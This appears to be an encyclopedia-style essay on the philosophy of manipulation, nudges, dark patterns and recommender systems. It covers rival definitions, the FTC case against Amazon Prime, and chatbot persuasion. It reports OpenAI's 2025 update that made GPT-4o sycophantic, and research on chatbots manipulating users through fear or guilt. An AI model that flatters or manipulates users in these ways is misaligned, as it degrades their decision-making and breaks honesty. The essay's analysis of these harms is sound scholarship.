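# Algorithmic manipulation and nudging: concepts, ethics and evidence of harm

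## What do manipulation, nudge and dark pattern mean?

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people usually regard as morally suspect. Philosophers disagree about its exact definition, but they contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives a person facts, evidence and reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which uses force or threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Algorithmic manipulation is manipulation through software that selects what each person sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the offers on a shopping site or the replies of a chatbot. Nudging means steering people's choices through the way options are presented, without removing any of them. A dark pattern is a website or app design that steers users into choices that serve the provider and that the users would probably not otherwise make. The three terms overlap, and critics of technology companies sometimes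 use them all for the same practice, but they come from different fields, and a practice can fit one without fitting the others.

### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) describes two ways of trying to get money from someone without manipulating her. Cody tells Valerie "your money or your life", which is coercion. Rick, a charity worker, points out to Valerie the moral reasons she has to help people in need, which is rational persuasion. Both kinds of influence also exist online. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom is coercing the hospital, while a travel chatbot that gives accurate emissions figures to someone choosing between train and plane is using rational persuasion.

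Manipulative tactics are just as familiar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, has failed to convince her with reasons, and is unwilling to use force. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. A digital example is fearmongering by a chatbot, which may work especially well on a user who is prone to anxiety, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*.

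These cases suggest a scale of pressure, from none in rational persuasion to the most in coercion, with manipulation in between. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this scale in their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, and it became the usual classification in medical ethics. In their example, a doctor can convince a patient to take a needed drug by giving reasons, or can coerce the patient into taking it. In between, the doctor can make clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses, and an intimidated patient may then agree for the sake of the relationship.

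The scale helps sort clear cases, but it does not define manipulation, because plenty of harmless conduct also lies between the two ends. For example, a candidate may dress up for a job interview to make an impression. One day's clothes are little evidence of what the candidate is normally like, so this is not rational persuasion, and it is plainly not coercion. Yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, makes the same objection to Faden, Beauchamp and King, who treat manipulation as roughly everything in the middle. On their account, a professor manipulates her students when she offers extra credit for attending a lecture, and a husband manipulates his wife when he flatters her to cheer her up after a hard day.

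The scale's second defect is that it measures only pressure. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys Othello by planting false suspicions in his mind while posing as his friend. Most people would call Iago a manipulator, but he works mainly by trickery, which has no obvious place in a ranking by pressure.

Todd (2013) discusses a man who wears cologne on a date and suggests two possible reasons why such dressing up seems innocent. The tactic does not depend on special knowledge of the other person, and people who agree to a date know and accept that such things go on. Todd adds that advertisers, too, typically know only general facts about human psychology, which may be why people hesitate to call ordinary advertising manipulation. If special knowledge of the target does matter, a feed built from one person's click history is easier to call manipulative than a billboard.

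In research on AI, El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, use "persuasion" differently, as an umbrella term for rational persuasion and manipulation, partly because the two can occur together. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. Two other senses of "manipulation" are best set aside. A pilot manipulates the controls of a plane without doing anything suspect, and philosophers of free will write about imaginary manipulators who reprogram someone's whole mind. The manipulation at issue in feeds and chatbots is closer to what Irving does to Tonya.

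### Two questions and two kinds of harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions about manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what makes them so. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, why.

People can agree that an act is manipulative without settling whether it is wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat an example from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which a politician silences a heckler through skilful manipulation and so avoids having security guards drag the man out. Everyone can agree that the politician manipulated the heckler and still think he did well. Some philosophers would say the manipulation was still a pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh it. Others would say it was not wrong at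 all.

Wood also argues against building wrongness into the meaning of "manipulation". When someone asks what is wrong with social media, the answer that it is manipulative sounds informative. But if "manipulative" meant "wrongful influence", the answer would only repeat that something is wrong.

What counts as manipulation and whether it is wrong are separate questions, but an answer to one limits the answers available to the other. Suppose a philosopher defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. Then even dressing up to impress a job interviewer is wrong, which few people would accept. Disputes about technology often confuse the two questions. A company accused of manipulating its users can reply either that its design is not manipulative or that it does no harm, and the two replies call for different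 evidence.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, and the distinction is useful well beyond chatbots. Process harm comes from the way a person is influenced, regardless of what follows. Outcome harm results from the changed belief or behaviour. If an AI system manipulates a user into believing that they have no friends, that is a process harm. If the user then self-harms, there is also an outcome harm.

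Rational persuasion causes no process harm under this scheme, though its outcomes can still be bad. For example, a chatbot might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues also require that the audience be able to follow the reasons. If an argument uses a language or technical jargon that the listener cannot understand, they class it as manipulation masked as rational persuasion.

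In this scheme, manipulation is linked to process harm partly by definition. El-Sayed and colleagues count a chatbot's output as manipulative only if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. A researcher who finds a guilt trip in a chat log would therefore also need to show that it was likely to degrade the user's decision-making to establish process harm in their sense.

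Outcome harm is even harder to establish. Advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight, and many other things in a person's life also affect the outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason to focus on the process, which developers can examine and change directly.

### Choice architecture, nudges and dark patterns

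The vocabulary of nudging comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their book *Nudge* (2008) opens with an invented character, Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large school system and discovers that she can change what children eat by rearranging the food. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. Carolyn is a choice architect, and so are people who design ballot papers and doctors who describe alternative treatments to patients. Websites have a choice architecture too, because any site's design affects what people choose and whether they choose at all (Sunstein, 2024).

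Thaler and Sunstein argue that no arrangement of choices is neutral. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a new phone has to come with some ringtone set. Preset options, or defaults, matter because many people never change them. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) lists defaults among the choice architect's main tools.

Under the 2008 definition, a nudge is any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without removing any options or significantly changing the financial costs and rewards. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines.

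Under this definition, a nudge doesn't have to be good for the person. A shop that puts sweets beside the till to raise its profits is nudging its customers. Thaler and Sunstein hope, though, that choice architects will make people better off "as judged by themselves", a policy they call libertarian paternalism. Whether nudges are manipulative is a separate dispute, and the answer depends largely on the particular nudge.

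The designer Harry Brignull coined "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces carefully crafted to trick users. He now prefers "deceptive pattern", and his book *Deceptive Patterns* (Brignull, 2023) begins with an offline parallel. At London's Gatwick Airport, travellers who have passed security must walk through a long, winding shop to reach the departure lounge, even if they are late. His digital example is a sign-up form from *Wired* magazine. A tick in the first and third rows of checkboxes meant that the reader wanted marketing messages, but a tick in the second and fourth rows meant the opposite. A reader in a hurry would probably get at least one row wrong.

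In a case involving far more people, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that Amazon had deceived tens of millions of people into joining its Prime subscription and then made it hard to leave. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the FTC objected to opt-out buttons with labels such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and to a many-step cancellation process called "Iliad". The FTC also cited internal documents in which staff described leading customers to unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Amazon replied that the company and its executives had always followed the law (Smith, 2025).

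Both nudges and dark patterns work through choice architecture, and a single feature can be both. A pre-ticked box for an unwanted newsletter is a nudge under the 2008 definition because it is easy to untick, and a dark pattern because it serves the company at the user's expense. A cancellation process like the one the FTC described is a dark pattern but hardly a nudge, since avoiding the charge takes real effort. Sunstein calls such deliberate obstruction "sludge".

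### How software selects what a person sees

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a very large stock to show a person, and in what order. Such systems drive Facebook, YouTube and TikTok (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*). The software typically predicts how likely the person is to click on, like, share or keep watching each candidate item, combines these predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Narayanan, 2023) found that the code Twitter published in March 2023 was a standard system of this type. Companies tune their feeds for measures such as session length and daily return visits because, according to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, these are proxies for the attention they sell to advertisers.

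In an A/B test, a company shows two or more versions of a page to randomly selected groups of users, compares what the groups do, and usually keeps the version that does best on its chosen measure. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers can use such tests to find the best length for a fake countdown timer, one that makes shoppers hurry without making them panic. The tests can also produce a dark pattern that nobody planned. If a search company tries a smaller "Sponsored" label and clicks on advertisements go up, the smaller label looks like a success, even if clicks rose only because fewer people noticed that the results were advertisements.

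With a chatbot, the selection happens largely in training. Developers give a numerical reward to responses that people rate well, and training makes similar responses more likely for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot became much more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

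### How the debate arose

Until recently, philosophers seldom studied ordinary manipulation for its own sake, but it came up in discussions of consent. If a doctor manipulates a patient into agreeing to an operation, the agreement seems invalid, so medical ethicists needed to explain what manipulation is. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* dates the first use of the term "informed consent" to 1957 and says serious discussion began only around 1972.

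In a parallel argument about advertising, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958, and philosophers made the same criticism in the 1980s. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone. In 1997 Michael Phillips used a large body of empirical evidence to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. Both replies have counterparts in current disputes about feeds and chatbots.

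After 2008, nudging brought the question into government. Blumenthal-Barby reported in 2012 that two US health agencies had awarded seven grants totalling $20 million for research on nudging doctors and health services to make better use of medical evidence. Businesses were learning the same techniques. Narayanan and colleagues trace dark patterns to a combination of three trends: old retail tricks, research on nudging, and "growth hacking", which means winning users quickly through design and marketing. They think neither the supporters nor the critics of nudging foresaw how readily companies would use it against their own customers.

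Worry about online targeting grew after the 2016 US presidential election, and philosophers then took up the subject. The philosophical studies of online manipulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites all date from 2019 or later. Chatbots have since added another concern. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that a chatbot can adjust its tactics to each reply and influence a person in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these exchanges.

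## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

Philosophers test definitions of manipulation on everyday cases. Wearing a good suit to a job interview and guilt-tripping someone both influence people without giving them good reasons, yet most people would call only the guilt trip manipulative.

Five cases illustrate most of the disagreements. The first is a guilt trip, from Barnhill's workshop paper *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, but her father thinks she should save her money. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. The second is a subliminal advert as people popularly imagine it, with a message such as "Drink Coke" that makes viewers buy without thinking. (Real subliminal adverts almost certainly have no such power.) The other three are a graphic warning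 about smoking, a child who nags a parent for a phone, and the candidate's suit. Most people would call the guilt trip, the advert and the nagging manipulative, but not the warning or the suit.

### Bypassing reason or damaging it

Gorin (2014) writes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. A hypothetical subliminal advert is the strongest example for this view, because it would produce behaviour without any reasoning.

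Taken literally, though, "bypass" is too strict a test for manipulation. Janice thinks about what her father says and then decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of the ordinary tactics Irving might use on Tonya bypasses her reasoning completely.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" can be read this way. This version covers the guilt trip, but also the suit and a smoking warning that tells smokers nothing new. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds that it would make all language manipulative, because listeners need tone, which is not an argument, as well as context to tell whether "Go on, do as you said!" is a command or a plea. Defining manipulation as hidden influence would narrow it again, but could exclude Janice's case, since she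 may know exactly what her father is doing.

Jason Hanna proposes that non-rational influence is manipulative only if it also makes the target's deliberation worse. A picture of diseased lungs may improve a smoker's deliberation by making vivid a danger he knew only as a statistic. Janice's guilt has the opposite effect, because it leads her to give her parents' worry more weight than it deserves.

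Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons well. The target then either fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo denies that manipulators bypass reasoning. Iago fits this account. His plot works only because Othello draws conclusions from the evidence in front of him, including a misplaced handkerchief. Subliminal advertising fits badly, since a message that worked without any reasoning would leave none to exploit.

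The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general problem for such accounts: there are many kinds of reasons. Suppose a woman's friend shames her into giving more to charity than she can afford. She may have responded badly to her financial reasons and well to her moral ones, so the accounts have to specify which reasons matter.

Gorin offers a counterexample to the view that manipulation must damage reasoning. Jacques believes that if God does not exist, life has no meaning and he has no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning worked properly throughout, yet Gorin thinks James manipulated him. Readers who think James did something worse than manipulation, or something different from it, will not be persuaded.

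Gorin's own account is that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In the full definition, which Cohen quotes, A manipulates B into doing something if A influences B deliberately and without coercion, and one of these conditions holds:

1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates A.
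3. B's reason does motivate A, but A leads B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default.

James seems to meet condition 2, since what motivates him is the inheritance.

Cohen finds counterexamples to nearly every part of this definition. A friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder meets condition 4 but isn't manipulative. Two people on a bad date who fill the silence with careless arguments about abstract ideas may give each other beliefs for bad reasons, but neither manipulates the other.

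In Cohen's most telling example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her about useful people she could meet there. He is really hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation in this, but he thinks David would be manipulating Dina if he instead approached her with the same advice, knowing that she was attracted to him. David's words and ulterior motive are the same in both cases, and nothing in Gorin's definition indicates that it matters who started the conversation. Cohen concludes that people must already be able to recognise manipulation to apply the definition correctly.

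### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A person acts manipulatively, on this account, when they try to move someone else's levers away from these settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most.

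This account, often called the trickery account, covers a wide range of cases. Iago gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts do not justify. As a prank, students supposedly conditioned the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by rewarding him with attention whenever he stepped towards the door, which gave him a desire that none of his reasons supported. In another of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to resist him. He tells her nothing false, but he draws her attention to something irrelevant to the decision.

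The trickery account also explains why some emotional appeals are not manipulative. Barnhill pairs Janice's guilt trip with a story in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends the weekend telling her that embezzling was wrong and she should return the money, and she returns it out of guilt. Barnhill does not count this as manipulation, and on Noggle's account it is not, because the guilt is appropriate. A vivid smoking warning is likewise not manipulative if the fear it arouses is in proportion to the danger.

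Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. In one example, a president is unsure about a harsh policy. If an adviser plays on his insecurity by flattering him as a man who makes tough decisions, the adviser manipulates him. If the adviser instead points out that looking tough will win him re-election, the president may become too self-interested and so fall short of an ideal, but Barnhill does not think he has been manipulated. Her 2014 definition therefore says that manipulation makes a person fall short of ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely to be against it in the context. The word "typically" leaves room for manipulation that helps its target. In one of her cases, a nurse gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by flirting with him.

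Noggle argued in 1996 that the influencer's own standard determines what counts as faulty. Werner (2024) reconstructs the argument in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. An objective standard looks unpromising because reasonable people disagree about whether, say, a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. If the target's standard applied, influencers could never know whether they were manipulating anyone. That leaves the influencer's standard, which has a parallel in lying, since whether a speaker lies depends on what the speaker believes.

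Judging manipulation by the influencer's own ideals leads to some strange verdicts. Noggle accepts that a racist who spreads racial fear, sincerely thinking it appropriate, does not act manipulatively. Werner gives a more extreme example, an invented character called Egon who values only the satisfaction of his own desires and believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions without leading them away from what he considers ideal for them, so by this standard he never manipulates anybody.

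Hanna prefers an objective standard, which would count both the racist and Egon as manipulators. But a worried parent who passes on a false health scare in good faith also gives people a faulty belief, and it would be odd to accuse her of manipulation. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage of the word is inconsistent. The choice of standard also matters for software. A ranking algorithm has no obvious view of what its users ought to believe or feel, so the influencer's standard would have to be applied to the people who built it.

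### Manipulation without deception

Noggle counts lying as one form of manipulation. Jack's reminder to Jill shows that manipulation doesn't always involve deception, though some have held that it does.

Cases in which someone deliberately causes a false belief without communicating anything false are harder to classify. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that these are manipulation and not deception. In one of his examples, a company makes its tranquilliser pills blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers come to think, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The company has misled them without communicating anything false, because a colour is neither true nor false. In another example, two neighbouring shops charge 3 per cent more for paying by credit card. One shop's sign calls the difference a card surcharge and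 the other's calls it a cash discount. Cohen expects most people to conclude that the shop with the "discount" is cheaper, although both signs are accurate.

He distinguishes deception from manipulation by how each interferes with judgment. Deception feeds false information into a judgment that is otherwise working normally, while manipulation makes the judgment itself work badly, for example by distracting or overloading the person. A doctor could mislead a patient with "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth" by giving far more detail than the patient can take in.

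Cohen argues that deception requires a falsehood that directly causes the false belief, but the falsehood need not be put into words. In an example from Kant, a man packs his suitcase in plain view so that others will think he is about to travel. Cohen counts this as deception because packing conventionally conveys that message. By the same test, a fake countdown timer on a shopping site is deceptive because it communicates a deadline that does not exist. How much a design implies will often be open to dispute, and a company could insist, for example, that a large green button has no more meaning than a blue pill.

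Cohen has moved further from Noggle over time. In 2017 he favoured treating deception as a kind of manipulation, but by 2025 he thought that some lies are not manipulative. For example, a grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a passer-by "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. The man deceives the passer-by but, in Cohen's view, gains no control over how the passer-by's mind works.

### Pressure and weakness of will

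A child who nags a parent for a phone may say nothing false and hide nothing. Nagging is therefore the strongest example for the pressure account, which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed in 1986 from their scale between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form. The account would miss subliminal adverts and Iago's tricks if it were treated as a complete definition.

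The obvious remedy is to accept both kinds, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 in one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. He first defined it as influence through deception, through pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure as a separate item, because he thought it manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

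*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) retells Rudinow's main example. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith announces he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and recommend admission. Smith has tricked the police into thinking he is a suicide risk. The admitting officer knows it was a trick but no longer has a reasonable alternative to admitting him.

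Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers many more cases than defining it as just one of them, but it does not explain why two such different things should share a name. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation tends to combine elements of deception and coercion. Many manipulators do use both, but a group of teenagers can pressure a friend to smoke without deceiving him.

In a 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. This "mistake account" is meant to identify what trickery and pressure have in common. Trickery puts a mistake into someone's beliefs, desires or emotions, and pressure leads to a mistaken choice. Suppose the parent buys the phone after a week of nagging, while still believing that the child should not have one. She has acted against her own better judgment, which philosophers call weakness of will or akrasia.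 Noggle holds that manipulative pressure works when, and because, the target chooses in this way. His 1996 paper anticipated this idea by counting temptation as manipulation, because it makes people want most what they do not think best. His example was Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread.

The disputed step is the claim that manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cohen's book on this point and leaves open whether the claim will prove convincing. One of Barnhill's cases shows why it might not. A couple are discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. That partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The reluctant partner agrees so as not to disappoint them. Sparing the children disappointment is a good reason, so the decision need not show weakness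 of will.

Barnhill calls this manipulating a situation rather than a person, and sets it aside. Noggle drew a similar line in 1996, when he compared Rudinow's kind of case to herding cattle and his own to riding a horse. A defender of the mistake account can therefore say that the camping trip is outside its subject. Cohen objects that "direct" and "indirect" manipulation blend into each other. He also thinks the restriction has become unacceptable now that most discussions of manipulation concern choice architecture, which works through a person's surroundings.

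Cohen has other counterexamples to the idea that manipulation must lead its target into a mistake. In one, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father would have walked on if asked in the street, but in the shop he is embarrassed by the contrast with the chocolates and wants to set an example, so he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated the father, even though the father acted on his own values and made no mistake.

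A defender could reply that the father's embarrassment has no bearing on how much the beggar needs the money, so the father has given it too much weight. But by that standard, very many choices would count as mistakes. Cohen makes this point about the cafeteria that puts salad at eye level. Taking the food in front of you is sensible on a short lunch break, and if a theory counts that as a mistake, it is hard to explain why being impressed by a good suit is not one. Some readers may also think the beggar merely chose his moment well, in which case the example does not count against Noggle's account.

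### Manipulation as a family of features

Some philosophers conclude from the many counterexamples that no definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is linked to many features, such as deceptiveness, shrewdness, pressure and interference with rational deliberation, but that no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

Cohen develops this idea into a theory in his 2025 book. In the chapter *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025), he argues that reasoned argument and other kinds of influence are so mixed together in ordinary life that sorting influences into rational and non-rational makes little sense. In his view, as certain aspects of an influence gradually change, people eventually start to see it as manipulation, that is, as one person operating another like a machine. Cohen calls this metaphor "mechanification" and considers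 it part of what the word "manipulation" means.

How well the metaphor fits depends on several features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- The influencer intends to work the target like a mechanism.
- The influence operates by "getting into the target's head".
- It exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
- It is not transparent.
- It has effects that the target does not want.
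- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

There is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence, because an influence can have more or fewer of these features, and to different degrees. This account fits the example of Dina and the party well. David's unprompted approach exploits her attraction to him, whereas an answer to a question she asked is just what she would expect.

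A theory this flexible is very hard to refute because it has no necessary conditions. Barnhill joked in her workshop paper that she would retreat to Ackerman's view once her audience had raised seventeen counterexamples to her own. Cohen's theory also depends on how people perceive an influence, and they often differ, as when critics disagree about whether a particular film is manipulative or merely sad. His concept is so broad that it includes calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation easier, which is one reason he denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

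### The five cases compared

The table applies each account to the five cases. Some verdicts are debatable, because words such as "non-rational" and "faulty" leave room for interpretation.

| Account: manipulation is influence that… | Guilt trip | Subliminal advert | Smoking warning | Nagging | Dressing up | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Usual judgment* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* | *yes* | *no* | |
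| bypasses reason completely | no | yes | no | no | no | Misses tactics that people notice and think about |
| uses non-rational means | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Includes harmless appeals to feeling |
| deliberately fails to track reasons | yes | yes | probably | yes | probably | Demands reasons where nobody expects them |
| damages the target's response to reasons | yes | disputed | no | unclear | unclear | Leaves open which reasons count |
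| induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion (trickery) | yes | yes | no | usually not | unclear | Misses open pressure |
| applies pressure short of coercion | yes | no | no | yes | no | Misses trickery |
| deceives or plays on a weakness | yes | yes | unclear | yes | unclear | Does not explain what unites the two |
| induces a mistake | yes | yes | no | yes, if the parent is weak-willed | unclear | Has to find a mistake behind all pressure |
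| resembles operating a machine (cluster) | strongly | strongly | weakly | partly | weakly | Draws no boundary |

The accounts differ on nagging partly because it can work in different ways. Noggle's 1996 paper treats sulking as a trick that makes the sulker's wishes seem more important than they are, and some nagging may do the same. But a parent whose child nags for a phone can give in from exhaustion, without coming to think that the phone matters more. Another parent may decide that a quiet evening is worth buying an ice cream. That parent has made no mistake, so the mistake account could not class the nagging as manipulation.

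Dressing up for a job interview is a difficult case for trickery and mistake accounts. One good suit is such weak evidence of a candidate's suitability that an interviewer who is impressed by it seems to have a faulty attitude. Noggle has written that it is not clear that such "impression management" deserves to be called manipulation. He could say that a candidate who sincerely believes he is the best person for the job is leading the interviewer towards the truth. That reply would not cover a candidate who knows he is unsuitable, yet his suit seems no more manipulative than anyone else's.

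Cohen's explanation is that people expect candidates to dress well, so the suit meets an accepted norm even though the interviewer's reaction falls short of an ideal. He also thinks convention largely settles what is sufficient under Sunstein's working definition, which counts an influence as manipulative if it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". This makes new kinds of influence harder to judge than old ones. For example, custom is less settled on how much a chatbot may flatter its users than on how a candidate should dress.

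### Doing without a definition

Several philosophers think much useful work can be done without resolving these disagreements. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that the important moral questions about manipulation do not require a definition of it. Barnhill proposed in 2022 that applied ethicists should identify the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sunstein (2025) doubts that any precise definition will capture the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against certain forms of manipulation.

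Barnhill's advice suits research on chatbots and websites because researchers can count false statements, guilt trips and invented deadlines separately, without first deciding between the mistake account and its rivals. They still have to choose what to count, and a tactic's name is often not enough to show whether it is objectionable. Frightening someone is objectionable when the danger is invented, but a smoking warning may frighten people just as much and leave them better informed.

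## Must online manipulation be hidden or intended?

Complaints about feeds and targeted advertising are often about influence that people do not notice. The hidden influence account of manipulation starts from this worry. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Critics have challenged both the secrecy and the intent requirements, and some of their best examples involve software.

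### The hidden influence account

A longer article by the same three scholars, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019), illustrates the idea with a car dealership whose manager wants her sales team to work late. If she offers overtime pay (persuasion) or threatens to fire anyone who refuses (coercion), the staff can see what she is doing and decide accordingly. But if she has no authority to fire anyone, her threat manipulates them by misleading them about their options. Susser and colleagues write that people feel used when they are coerced and played when they are manipulated.

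Two examples about drinking show how this view differs from Noggle's trickery account. In the first, a man loves martinis but ought not to drink, and his friends openly tempt him with the best ones until he gives in. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because he knew what his friends were doing and could take it into account. In the second, other friends who know he worries about his weight share articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads the articles, suspects nothing and stays sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though he would agree that he made the better choice.

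The verdict on the articles is hard to accept if the articles were accurate, because the friends then gave the man facts to weigh and hid only their motive. Cohen's David also hid a motive when he answered Dina's question about the party, and Cohen did not consider that manipulation.

Weaknesses matter to this account because they explain how an influence can work unnoticed. For example, people give too much weight to facts that come easily to mind, so a manipulator can mention a true but unimportant fact at the right moment. But the longer article treats secrecy as the only strictly necessary condition. It treats exploiting a weakness as the means of manipulation, which becomes more effective when it targets a person's particular weakness. Jongepier and Klenk instead list opacity, along with personalisation, among the "aggravating factors" that can make online manipulation more effective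 or harder to contest.

Sunstein objects that it is hard to say exactly what must be hidden. A government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets does not usually explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. Most smokers can guess that health officials want them to stop and are using disgust to help. The warnings would be a hidden influence only if that assumption were false, for instance if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce them so that smokers would drink instead.

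This reply has the odd implication that a ranking system could stop being manipulative, without any change to its code, because newspapers had explained how it worked. Whether a feed's influence is hidden depends on what its users assume about feeds, and those assumptions change.

Susser and colleagues give three reasons why digital technology suits hidden influence. Tracking easily reveals people's weaknesses. Websites and apps can then change what they show each visitor and choose when to show it. People also do so much on screens that there are many opportunities to influence them this way. Their clearest example is a leaked Facebook document. An Australian newspaper reported in 2017 that the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing an advert just then. Facebook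 called the report misleading and denied that it offered such targeting.

Their verdicts on the ride-hailing company Uber are more surprising. Uber showed its drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand, which Susser and colleagues call clearly manipulative. Uber also lined up the next passenger before a ride had ended, and told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues do not count these tactics as manipulation, because drivers can see what Uber is doing. They would count the messages as manipulation if Uber secretly timed them for when a driver had bills to pay.

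In their view, manipulation also has to succeed, just as deceiving someone requires creating a false belief, whereas a person can lie without being believed. Since success is often impossible to check from outside, they also define a manipulative practice as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose chief executive boasted of using personal data and personality profiles to tailor messages to voters, engaged in such a practice whether or not it changed any votes.

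### Influence in plain sight

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, Janice's father openly tries to make her feel guilty about her holiday, and most people would still say that he manipulates her. In a digital example, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but she still begins to have doubts.

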